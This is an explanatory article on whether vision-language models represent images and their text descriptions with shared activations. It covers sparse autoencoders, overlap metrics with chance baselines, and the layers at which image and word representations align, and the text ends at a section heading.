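# Activation overlap between images and text descriptions in vision-language models, and what sparse autoencoders reveal of it

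## How images and text enter the same model, and what a sparse autoencoder extracts

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs combine a large language model, which predicts each next piece of text from what comes before it, with a second network that turns images into vectors (lists of numbers). The model computes many more vectors, called activations, between input and output. Researchers can record the activations for one input and compare them with those for another.

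A photograph of a lighthouse in a storm and the sentence "A lighthouse stands on a rock while storm waves break over it" have the same theme. Do they produce more similar activations than the photograph and a sentence about tax law would? If they do, does the photograph also cause the model to use what it learned about lighthouses in pretraining, the long first phase of training on very large bodies of text (and, in some models, images)? Similar activations alone would not settle this second question. The photograph might produce a vector much like the one for the word "lighthouse" without any later layer using it, or the model might name the lighthouse correctly by a route that plain text never takes.

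### From pixels and words to one stream

LLaVA, an early open model, is the easiest to follow. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from a vision encoder and a language model, Vicuna, that had both already been trained. The encoder cuts the lighthouse photograph into square patches. Several later models of this type use images 336 pixels a side, which patches of 14 by 14 pixels divide into a 24 by 24 grid, or 576 patches. The encoder then computes one vector per patch. It mixes information between patches, so the vector for the lantern room can also include some information about the waves below it.

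These vectors do not yet fit the language model, whose word vectors have a different length and a different layout. A small trained map, the adapter, carries them across. In LLaVA the adapter is a single matrix W:

H = W · Z

Here Z holds the patch vectors and H holds the resulting vectors, each with as many dimensions as a word vector. An image token is a position in the language model's input that holds a vector from H instead of a word vector.

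A tokenizer splits the sentence into words and pieces of words, and the model looks up a learned vector for each. The language model then treats these vectors and the image's patch vectors alike. In the Qwen2.5-VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors are placed in the context like any other token embeddings.

At every position, whether it began as a patch or as a word, the language model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vectors, computes an update and adds it:

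new vector = old vector + update

Part of the update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and part comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The same weights process image and text tokens, and their vectors have the same number of coordinates, so one can subtract an image token's vector from a word's, measure the angle between them, or search both for the same direction. The vectors may still not match, because a space of thousands of dimensions has ample room for images and words to lie far apart.

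A clean comparison requires running the model twice, once on the photograph and once on the sentence. If the sentence followed the photograph in a single run, attention could carry information from the photograph into the sentence's activations, and the two would look alike for that trivial reason.

Some newer models depart from this scheme. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an adapter that compresses each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one image token, which enters at the language model's input. A second route, adapted from a design called DeepStack, adds features from intermediate layers of the vision encoder to the residual stream at the language model's first three layers. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) tested which route the answers depend on. They recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue,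 sent the altered version through only one route, and asked for the object's colour. In two Qwen3-VL models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the edit changed 65 to 74 percent of the answers when sent through the input and none when sent through the second route. In the original DeepStack model, whose second route carries a sharper view of the picture, the figures were 5 percent and 63 percent.

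Qwen3-VL's later features do have an effect, though. When Du and colleagues washed out the colour of synthetic images at the input only, conflicting features at the later layers had more influence on the relative scores of the two colours. This affects layer-by-layer comparisons, since an image token in the first few layers of such a model changes partly because of new image data and not only because of the language model's computation.

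### Frozen, fine-tuned and native models

What overlap would prove depends on what the language model had learned before images came in. VLMs differ a good deal here.

In some vision-language models, the language model stays frozen. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, trained a vision encoder to produce output from which a frozen language model could generate the right caption. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, also froze the vision encoder and trained only a linear map between it and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. With a suitable encoder, the combined model described images and answered questions about them roughly as well as models with more trainable parts.

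Merullo and colleagues tested three image encoders: CLIP, which was trained with captions; a network trained with category labels; and BEIT, which was trained without language. All three conveyed visual properties, such as whether an animal is large or small, about equally well. BEIT was worse at conveying exact categories, such as whether the animal is a hippo or an elephant. The researchers conclude that language models and vision models organise concepts in similar ways. The results give this some support, because a linear map can rotate and stretch a space but cannot separate hippos from elephants unless the encoder has already done most of the separation. They do not prove it, because the map was trained on captions to place images in the language model's space, and the layers that process its output are nonlinear.

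A frozen model is the clearest case for studying pretrained content, because it processes the lighthouse photograph with weights learned entirely from text. Its captions can still mislead because of what Merullo and colleagues call "LM runoff". After writing "the beach", the model may mention a sandcastle because the words often occur together, whether or not the picture contains one. Similarly, if a caption of the lighthouse mentions a keeper who isn't in the picture, the model has surely drawn on stored content, but the word "lighthouse" in the caption may have triggered it, rather than the image tokens.

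LLaVA's language model was frozen only in the first stage of training, when Liu and colleagues trained the matrix W alone on 595,000 image-text pairs. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. Qwen3-VL was trained in the same order on far more data, with about 67 billion tokens for the adapter alone and then roughly 2.1 trillion for all the weights. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, point to earlier findings that fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits that a language model already has. It is reasonable to guess that this holds for 158,000 examples, but much bolder to guess that it holds for two trillion tokens, and image training could well have created the overlap in Qwen3-VL.

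Native multimodal pretraining, also called early fusion, has no text-only stage. One decoder learns from scratch on sequences that contain both patch vectors and text tokens. *More Than Seeing* (2026) notes that the loss covers only the text tokens, so the model never has to predict a patch. Some versions keep a ready-made vision encoder in front of the decoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that the field has increasingly moved toward native multimodal pretraining, with Llama 4 and Gemini among the examples. What such a model learned in pretraining may therefore have come from images as well as text.

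*Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that the order of training can affect a model's internal structure. When text came first, it became the primary modality for learning from examples in the prompt, because training on text had already formed the circuit for the task. Joint training from the start reversed the asymmetry, but in that experiment the answer labels were also right next to the second modality's tokens, which favoured that modality.

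Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, estimated how much training on text helps a model with images. They trained language models on varying amounts of text, added images, and fitted a formula for the loss on captions, which measures how badly the model predicts them. In the fit, one text token contributed about 0.013 as much as one caption token. For web documents that mix images with running text, the figure was 1.34, so plain text was at least as useful as the mixed documents. The caption result is a reason not to assume that knowledge from text transfers freely to images. But it comes from a model of only about 300 million parameters and from short, poor-quality web captions, and the loss doesn't show which concepts two inputs share.

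All of these models differ from joint-embedding models, the best known of which is CLIP. CLIP doesn't generate text. It has an image encoder and a text encoder that share no layers. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space (*CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia*, 2024). On the text side, the vector at the last token represents the whole sentence (*TuneVLSeg*, 2024). Training pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

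CLIP is trained to place the lighthouse photograph and its description close together, so overlap between them is expected there. Overlap in a VLM is more interesting because the usual training loss has no term that compares image tokens with words. However, LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, so captions have already influenced its patch vectors before the language model receives them, and some of the overlap in LLaVA may come from CLIP's training.

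### From neurons to directions

The question also started with CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons (single coordinates of a layer's activations) that respond to the same subject whether it is photographed, drawn or named in writing. One fires for Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". Neuroscientists had described similar neurons in humans in 2005, including one that responds to the actress Halle Berry.

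Goh and colleagues studied only CLIP's vision side, and "text" in their work means letters inside a picture. CLIP's response to such letters makes it easy to fool. With the word "iPod" pasted eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5 percent. These neurons show that a vision network can link a thing to its written name, but not whether a picture and a typed sentence produce overlapping activations inside a language model.

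Single neurons are an awkward unit for studying this overlap. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from one late layer of CLIP and found a clear interpretation for 76 percent. Another 18 percent were polysemantic, and they could not interpret the remaining 6 percent. Most people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own and are represented only by a combination of several. OpenAI's post on the same work, *multimodal neurons*, mentions that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that CLIP represents it as a direction in activation space or some more complicated shape.

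The linear representation hypothesis takes the simpler of these two options. It assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction, that the distance along it gives the strength of the concept, and that an activation is roughly a sum of such contributions:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction and each a is its strength, and most of the strengths are zero. A neuron is one axis of the space, and a concept need not lie along an axis. A space can also hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes, if only a few are in use at once. The hypothesis has known exceptions. Rajaram and colleagues cite the days of the week, which some language models seem to encode nonlinearly.

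### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are such sums, one can try to recover the terms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the standard form. For an activation x, the encoder computes

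z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then computes the reconstruction

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent. The matching column of W_dec is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the magnitudes of all latent activations, weighted by λ. Without this penalty, the SAE could spread each input activation over many latents, none of which would need to be interpretable.

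A toy case shows the trade. Let the activations have two coordinates and the SAE three latents, with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder use the same directions, with a bias of −0.5 for each latent; the decoder bias is zero. Suppose that an image token from the lighthouse photograph has the activation x = (3, 1). The encoder first gets

- 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 for latent 1
- 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for latent 2
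- −1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.5 for latent 3

ReLU sets the last to zero, so z = (2.5, 0.5, 0) and two latents are active. The reconstruction is 2.5 · (1, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 1) = (2.5, 0.5), and the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. A perfect reconstruction, with z = (3, 1, 0), would give a loss of 0 + 4 = 4. The L1 penalty thus pushes an SAE toward activations that are too small.

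TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty, keeping the k largest latents and setting the rest to zero. In the toy case, without the encoder bias, k = 2 gives the exact vector (3, 1), while k = 1 gives (3, 0) and an error of 1. The choice of k fixes in advance the number of active latents, called L0. In an L1-trained SAE, L0 varies from token to token, and changing λ adjusts only its average.

If the word "lighthouse" in the sentence has the activation (2.8, 0.2), the ReLU encoder gives z = (2.3, 0, 0). The photograph and the word both activate latent 1, but only the photograph activates latent 2. If latent 1 stood for lighthouses and latent 2 for rough sea, we could describe what the two inputs have in common, which we cannot do from the angle between two vectors.

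Real dictionaries are far larger. Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT, a successor of LLaVA, with about 32,000 latents each, eight times the number of coordinates. On average, only five latents were active per token. With so few active, the latents miss part of the original activation, which is left in the reconstruction error. Replacing the activations of image tokens with reconstructions lowered the model's scores on visual question benchmarks only slightly, but replacing the activations at all positions reduced the scores to near chance and made the answers incoherent. The researchers attribute this to the SAEs' training data, which was mostly captions and had little resemblance to multiple-choice questions.

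An SAE's dictionary depends on the activations it is trained on, so a dictionary trained only on text may lack latents for purely visual content. The loss also doesn't require one latent per concept. A single latent may activate on both images and text about the same concept, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude. But if images and text occupy separate regions of activation space (the modality gap), an SAE can reach a lower loss by using one latent for lighthouses in images and another for lighthouses in text.

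## What counts as overlap, and how to measure it

When one latent activates on both the lighthouse photograph and the word "lighthouse", the model may have a single concept of a lighthouse. Having a single concept could mean three different things, some much harder to establish than others.

The weakest claim is shared activation, meaning that the same latents are active for both inputs. A stronger claim is shared direction, meaning that the concept adds a vector in the same direction to the residual stream whether it comes from a picture or from words, though the vector's strength may differ. The strongest is shared use, meaning that later layers also respond to this vector in the same way for both inputs. For example, removing the vector for lighthouses would make the model less likely to mention them whether it was given a picture or a description. A shared feature is a latent or direction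 that stands for one concept in both images and text. In the strict sense, the term also requires shared use.

A latent can activate for both images and text even if the model represents the concept along a different direction in each, because the latent's single decoder direction belongs to the SAE and can differ from the model's own directions. Suppose a latent has the direction (1, 0), and the model represents lighthouses along (0.8, 0.6) for images and (0.8, −0.6) for text. The latent gets a value of 0.8 from each, but the cosine between the two directions is only 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, an angle of about 74 degrees. Conversely, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, point out that a latent can activate for only one modality even though its direction is almost unrelated to modality. This can happen because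 the SAE keeps only the highest-scoring latents, and one modality's inputs may consistently score higher.

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart the directions are in CLIP and three other joint-embedding models. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings from COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. To find latents with the same meaning, they correlated each image latent's activations with each text latent's across matched image-caption pairs. They measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the latents' decoder directions. An image latent and a text latent for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42 (an angle of about 55 degrees). Even for latent pairs with correlations of 0.8 or above, the distances did not cluster near zero.

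Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so directions 55 degrees apart are meaningfully similar, though clearly not identical. Some of that angle may come from the SAEs themselves. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs on the same embeddings with different random seeds, the average similarity between matched decoder directions was only 0.16, although it was 0.92 for the 512 most active latents. The distance between two SAEs trained on the same modality is therefore a useful baseline for the distance between modalities.

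Establishing shared use requires an intervention, because activations and directions alone are not enough. For example, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) removes a latent at the patches where it is active and compares the effect on its associated word with the effect of removing a control latent.

### Jupiter, yellow and the latent that is always on

A latent can pass these tests for the wrong reason. For example, a latent might activate on both a photograph of a page with the printed word "Jupiter" and the typed word. It might have the same direction and even the same use in both cases, since the model could go on to mention the largest planet each time. But the photograph contains no planet, and the vision encoder may have read the letters, as CLIP did with "iPod". To find out whether a picture of Jupiter has anything in common with a text about it, researchers need a photograph of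 the planet without any writing. Testing another printed word, such as "Jumper", would help to distinguish a latent for Jupiter from a latent for printed letters.

A latent that fires on almost every input will fire on both the image and the text in almost any pair, even an unrelated one. It has one direction, and removing it may damage the model's output equally for images and text, but it doesn't represent a concept. Cross-modal overlap therefore counts only similarity beyond what unrelated pairs produce.

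Real SAEs can come close to this extreme. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an SAE for the internal messages VLM agents pass to each other. Only 50 of its 4,096 latents ever activated, and the top ten appeared in all nine tasks. On average, two tasks shared 91 percent of their active latents. The paper warns that such values may be inflated because the sets are saturated, and calls for comparisons with random sets of the same size.

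A latent that activates on photographs of bananas and on the word "yellow" may be a good shared feature, but for the colour rather than the fruit. A photograph of bananas and a text about New York taxis would both activate it, while a text about bananas that leaves out their colour might not. Random unrelated pairs would rarely reveal this, because most texts mention nothing yellow, so the comparison also needs near misses, such as the bananas with the taxis, or the lighthouse with a text about a pier in a storm. The model could also use the latent differently in images and in text. In images it might help to tell ripe fruit from unripe, while in text it might mostly make "submarine" more likely as the next word.

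### Comparing raw activations

The simplest measure needs no SAE. If x is the activation for an image and y the activation for a text, their centred cosine similarity is

s(x, y) = (x − μ_img) · (y − μ_txt) / (‖x − μ_img‖ ‖y − μ_txt‖)

where μ_img and μ_txt are the average activations for many images and many texts. Centring is necessary because of the modality gap. In CLIP and SigLIP, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that two images, or two texts, are closer together on average than an image and a text.

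Suppose images have a mean of (5, 0) and texts have a mean of (0, 5). The lighthouse photograph is at (6, 1), its description is at (1, 6), and a photograph of a tax form is at (4, −1). The raw cosine is 0.32 between the lighthouse photograph and its description, but 0.92 between the two photographs. After centring, the lighthouse photograph and its description are both at (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. The tax form photograph is at (−1, −1), and its cosine with either of them is −1.

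Centring removes a shift between the two regions but not a rotation. If images and texts had the same internal layout turned at different angles, their centred cosine could be near zero. Researchers can still detect a common layout by comparing neighbours. For each matched pair, they list the k images nearest to the image and the k texts nearest to the text, then count how many of the listed images and texts are matched to each other. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) instead fits a linear map from a vision model's representations to a language model's, and a second map in the opposite direction. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values on held-out items. A high score shows that the two spaces contain related information, but not that they share a direction, because the researchers supplied the map and the models may contain nothing equivalent.

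*When Vision Becomes Text* (2026) measures how much of the centred image-token activations lies within the subspace of the text activations, a share that rises through the layers of LLaVA-1.5. This measure doesn't use matched image-text pairs, so a lighthouse patch could score just as well if its activation were close to those for words about tax law. The chance level also rises with the number of dimensions in the subspace. A subspace with 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions would contain a quarter of a random vector's squared length on average.

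### Comparing latents

With an SAE, one can compare the sets of active latents. The Jaccard overlap of two sets A and B is the number of latents in both, divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the toy SAE, the photograph and the word shared one of the two active latents, so J = 1/2.

What would chance produce? As an illustration, take a dictionary of 32,768 latents and keep the top 1 percent, or 328, for each input. If the two sets are independent and every latent is equally likely, they share on average

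328 × 328 / 32,768 ≈ 3.3 latents

and J is about 3.3 / 652.7, or 0.005. Now let 100 latents fire strongly on everything, so that they fill 100 places in both sets. The remaining 228 places have only 228 × 228 / 32,668 ≈ 1.6 latents in common. The sets now share 101.6 of 554.4 latents, and J is about 0.18. It has risen 36-fold although the inputs have no concept in common.

If latent i is active for a fraction pᵢ of images and qᵢ of texts, an unrelated image and text share Σ pᵢqᵢ active latents on average. Latents that are often active in both modalities raise this sum, and a split dictionary, in which most latents respond to only one modality, lowers it. Researchers therefore can't calculate the chance level from the dictionary's size alone and have to measure it on mismatched pairs.

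The top 1 percent can also be too large a set. Rajaram and colleagues reported five active latents per token. At that rate, a ten-token description would activate at most about 50 latents, and the other 278 places in the top 1 percent would go to latents with a value of zero.

Jaccard overlap can also compare two latents, using the set of inputs on which each is active. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) did this for two text models, finding the best match in one model for each of 12,288 latents in the other. The scores ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. It is hard to know whether these are high because, as the paper notes, such comparisons have no established baseline.

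Other scores measure how a single latent's activity is split between images and text. Papadimitriou and colleagues define a modality score as the latent's average activation on images divided by the sum of its averages on images and texts. A score of 1 means the latent is active only on images, 0 means only on text, and 0.5 means equally on both. In a VLM, the averages should be per token, as in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*. If a latent averages 0.1 on both 576 image tokens and 12 words, its totals are 57.6 and 1.2, and using those would give a score of 0.98 instead of 0.5. Even a latent with a score of 0.5 may not represent one concept, because it could fire on bananas in images and on tax law in text.

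Correlation over matched pairs avoids this problem. For latent i on the image side and latent j on the text side, it is

cᵢⱼ = Corr(zᵢ(image), zⱼ(text))

When i and j are the same latent, a high value means that its activation rises and falls with the content of both the image and the text. A latent with constant activation does not count as overlap. When i and j differ, a high correlation can indicate that the two latents represent the same concept, as with the baseball pair. Jaccard overlap would count such a pair as no overlap.

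To combine activation with direction, Papadimitriou and colleagues define a Bridge Score:

Bᵢⱼ = E[zᵢ(image) · zⱼ(text)] × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here E is the average over matched pairs, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the decoder directions. Because the average product is not a correlation, a latent that is strongly active on every input gets a high Bridge Score with itself. Subtracting the average product for mismatched pairs would correct this.

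### wMPPC across 21 encoders

Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025), in *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts*, used correlation to compare whole models. They trained separate SAEs on 21 image and text encoders. For each latent i of encoder A, they found the highest correlation with any latent j of encoder B:

ρᵢ = maxⱼ Corr(fᵢ of A, fⱼ of B)

Their measure, weighted max pairwise Pearson correlation (wMPPC), is a weighted average of these values:

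wMPPC(A→B) = Σ Sᵢρᵢ / Σ Sᵢ

The weight Sᵢ is the latent's total activation over the dataset, so frequent and strong latents count most. To avoid matching patches with words, Cornet and colleagues used one overall vector for each image and each caption. These are the averages for ten large encoders:

| Dataset | Layers | Image → image | Image → text | Text → image | Text → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
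| COCO | all | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| COCO | last | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
| Laion (web captions) | last | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| Flowers | last | 0.377 | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.281 |

On COCO, the cross-modal scores stay about the same when the search covers only the last layers, even though these contain far fewer latents. Cornet and colleagues conclude that image and text encoders share information mostly in their last layers.

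Two encoders can work well together and still have a low wMPPC. SigLIP2's encoders were trained together to match images with captions, but over all layers they scored only 0.050 from text to image and 0.171 from image to text. BERT, a text encoder, and DINOv2, an image encoder, were not trained together, yet they scored 0.177 and 0.233 in the same two directions. The whole vectors from SigLIP2's encoders may match even though their SAEs divide the vectors up differently. wMPPC also cannot test for a shared direction, because each encoder has its own activation space.

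Cornet and colleagues take the gap between 0.050 and 0.171 to mean that SigLIP2's text encoder has many concepts that image encoders lack. A single symmetric score would have hidden this difference, which is why it matters to measure overlap in both directions.

### Matched against mismatched pairs

Choosing the best match from thousands of latents raises the score expected by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that even untrained SAEs match human-labelled concepts better as their dictionaries grow, because more latents produce more accidental correlations.

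Cornet and colleagues tested for chance by shuffling, and wMPPC fell from 0.5854 to 0.0125. This control compared two SAEs trained on the same image encoder, so it isn't a baseline for images against text. The shuffled value is also low largely because COCO has 118,287 images. As a rough illustration, suppose that chance correlations over L pairs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√L. The largest of 8,192 such correlations would then be about 3.8/√L, which is 0.011 for all of COCO but 0.27 for 200 pairs. That is higher than any cross-modal average in the table, so a small experiment could find a "best match" of about 0.27 for every latent without any real correspondence.

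Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a general test that works with any similarity score. One keeps the images in order, shuffles the texts, computes the score again, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses 500 shuffles, so its lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. Always-on latents and properties specific to each modality remain in the shuffled data, so they raise the baseline along with the real score.

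If researchers report only the highest-scoring layer or pair of layers, they must also take the highest score from each shuffle. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be higher than a typical one.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to earlier evidence that vision models and language models become more alike as they grow. Most of the trend in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained significant. The chance overlap between neighbour lists is also easy to calculate. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours among n items, or 1 percent for 10 neighbours among 1,001 items. For measures of overall geometry, chance similarity grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, and VLM activations have thousands of dimensions.

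A low p-value only rules out chance. In a varied set of photographs, the difference between indoor and outdoor scenes might be enough to produce a low p-value, so the near misses are still necessary.

### Positions, patches and prompts

Even a well-calibrated overlap score can mislead if researchers read the wrong token positions, because words that come after the image can carry visual information too. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) masks either the image tokens or the text tokens to separate the modalities. It then favors SAEs trained on the text tokens, because their latents stay closest to those of the original language model. That suits its aim of comparing a VLM with the language model inside it, but the same choice would be risky in a test of overlap between images and text, since it would compare words with words. Researchers should also leave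 out the fixed parts of the prompt, such as the instruction, because they are the same in both runs.

The photograph has hundreds of patches and the sentence perhaps a dozen words, so researchers must also decide how to pool each latent's values into a single number for each input. Suppose a lighthouse latent has the value 8 on 12 of 576 patches, and a sky latent has the value 1 on 300. Averaging gives 0.17 for the lighthouse and 0.52 for the sky, while taking the maximum gives 8 and 1. The maximum preserves strong activations on small objects, but it also picks up chance activations. A latent that fires at random on 1 percent of tokens has a 99.7 percent chance of firing at least once across 576 patches and an 11 percent chance across 12 words. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* limits the problem by scoring only latents that typically cover less than a quarter of the image.

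*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) avoids pooling, but compares only texts. For each token in one text, it finds the token in the other with the most active latents in common. It averages these counts and repeats the comparison in the opposite direction. If the method were applied to images, the word "lighthouse" could match the few patches that show the tower. But each word would be compared with 576 patches and could match one by chance, so the baseline would need the same search.

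Descriptions also vary in how well they fit their images. Cornet and colleagues report a last-layer image-to-text wMPPC of 0.213 with COCO's human-written captions and 0.119 with captions scraped from the web. They suspect that the web captions match their images less well, so low overlap may reflect poor captions rather than a separation within the model. *Through the LENS* (2026) uses image-caption pairs to test whether activations from LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL can retrieve the matching item in the other modality. This test includes mismatched pairs by design, but a caption that fits several images will still cause errors.

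A caption also differs from a definition. The caption of the lighthouse photograph mentions rocks and waves, which could account for all of its overlap with the image. A definition of a lighthouse mentions ships and navigation. Overlap with the definition would be better evidence for the theme, but it might be lower only because the definition covers things that no photograph shows.

Naming the theme in the image prompt can create overlap that comes from the shared word rather than the picture. For example, "Describe this lighthouse" puts the word "lighthouse" in the image run as well as the text run. A neutral prompt such as "Describe this image" avoids this. It also helps to include a text description that omits the name, such as "a tall coastal tower with a lamp that warns ships". If the overlap remains with that description, it cannot depend on the word alone.

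### LLaVA and the clock

A small experiment by Olson and colleagues is the closest published work to the lighthouse question. They trained a ReLU SAE on middle-layer activations from LLaVA 1.5 while the model captioned photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes. For the text side, they gave the model no image and asked it to define a class, with questions such as "What is a clock?" For the image side, they gave it a photograph from the same class and asked for a description without mentioning the class label. They then compared the top 1 percent of latents and found that similar ones were active on both sides for nearly all the classes they examined.

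However, the image-side latents came from the model's written response, not from the image tokens. Even if the request never named the clock, the response could have named it or mentioned its hands and numerals. The overlap may therefore be between two texts about clocks, both written by LLaVA. The photograph did lead the model to produce suitable words, but reading the response is enough to show that.

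Olson and colleagues call the result a qualitative observation that needs validation. They give no overlap score and no comparison between different classes, so latents that are always active, or that respond to the style of LLaVA's explanations, could account for some of the overlap. Their evidence is for shared activation, and they did not test whether the model uses the latents in the same way for images and text. They close by suggesting that shared vision-language representations are an emergent property of language models, which goes well beyond this evidence.

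In a second experiment, they did look at image tokens, with one SAE on the adapter's output and another at layer 6. Patches active at the adapter mostly stayed active at layer 6, and others became active too. This suggests that visual detail survives into the early layers, but the experiment didn't compare the patches with text, so it doesn't test overlap with words.

The clock experiment would be easy to strengthen. Reading latents from the image tokens would keep LLaVA's own words out of the comparison. Each definition could also be compared with images from the other 999 ImageNet classes as a baseline. Some of these classes are near misses, such as digital watches for the definition of a clock.

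## At which layer raw activations for an image and its description align

Olson and colleagues looked for common latents at one middle layer of LLaVA. The language model in a VLM has dozens of layers (Gemma 3 4B has 34), and researchers disagree about the layer at which an image's activations begin to match those of its description.

Studies disagree about the layer at which image tokens begin to resemble words in the language model. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, studied LLaVA's image patches and concluded that the resemblance emerges only in the middle to late layers. Venhoff and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion using SAEs trained on text. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, argue that for many concepts the two align from the first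 layer. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, likewise found most image tokens interpretable at every layer.

The layer at which alignment begins affects how much of the model's pretrained content it can use on an image. If the patches of a photograph of a lighthouse resemble the word "lighthouse" at layer 1, every later layer that learned to process the word can, in principle, process the patches in the same way. If the resemblance begins at layer 25, most of the layers have already processed the patches in a form that doesn't resemble the word.

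### Reading patches with the output vocabulary

At its last layer, a language model compares the current vector h with one stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary:

score(v) = u_v · h

The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the same stored vectors to h from an earlier layer. If "tower" gets the highest score at a patch of the lighthouse, the patch decodes to "tower" at that layer.

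LLaVA isn't trained to make predictions at image tokens, so it isn't obvious that this should work for images. Neo and colleagues first checked that information about an object is located in the tokens for its patches. When they replaced the tokens on and next to an object, about 33 of 576, with an average image token, LLaVA 1.5 left the object out of 72 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it. When they replaced 40 random tokens instead, it left the object out of only 2 percent.

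They then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs, each with one large object. In the best layer for each photograph, 23.7 percent of the object's patches decoded to its class name. The best layer was, on average, 25.7 of 33. Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises the percentage, but requiring the class name lowers it, because many patches decode to something more specific. For example, one patch of a patterned sweater decoded to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond". In Qwen2-VL-2B, only 6.5 percent of the object's patches decoded to the class name in the best layer, which was 25.1 of 29 on average, although a few patches decoded correctly even in early layers.

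*Encoded but Unused* (2026) later showed the same pattern in LLaVA. In one example, image patches of a plate decode to "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward. The layer where this begins varies between objects.

Neo and colleagues also blocked attention from an object's patches and their neighbours to the position where LLaVA 1.5 gives its answer. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 had no effect, while blocking it in layers 15 to 24 reduced accuracy to 82 percent of its original level. Some of the information about the object therefore reaches the answer position in those later layers, though the patches may have contained it much earlier.

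The logit lens is biased toward late layers because training fits the vectors u only to the last layer. Suppose the photograph and the typed word both represent a lighthouse along (1, 0) at layer 5, and later layers rotate this to (0, 1), the direction of u for "lighthouse". The score at layer 5 is then zero for both, even though their activations are identical.

The logit lens can also fail in early layers when the input is plain text. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave Chinese text to Llama-3, a language model trained mostly on English. In the early layers, the logit lens could not read out the next word above chance in either language, and the English translation became clearly more probable than the Chinese word only after layer 17. An unreadable early layer is therefore no evidence that images and text differ there.

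The late layers pose a different problem because they predict the next word rather than represent the current one. When Krojer and colleagues gave a model a picture of written text, the logit lens decoded the patch containing the word "couch" as "potato". *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that patches at layers 26 to 28 often decode to commas, articles and prepositions. After a component common to text in general was removed, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

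### Comparing patches with words in context

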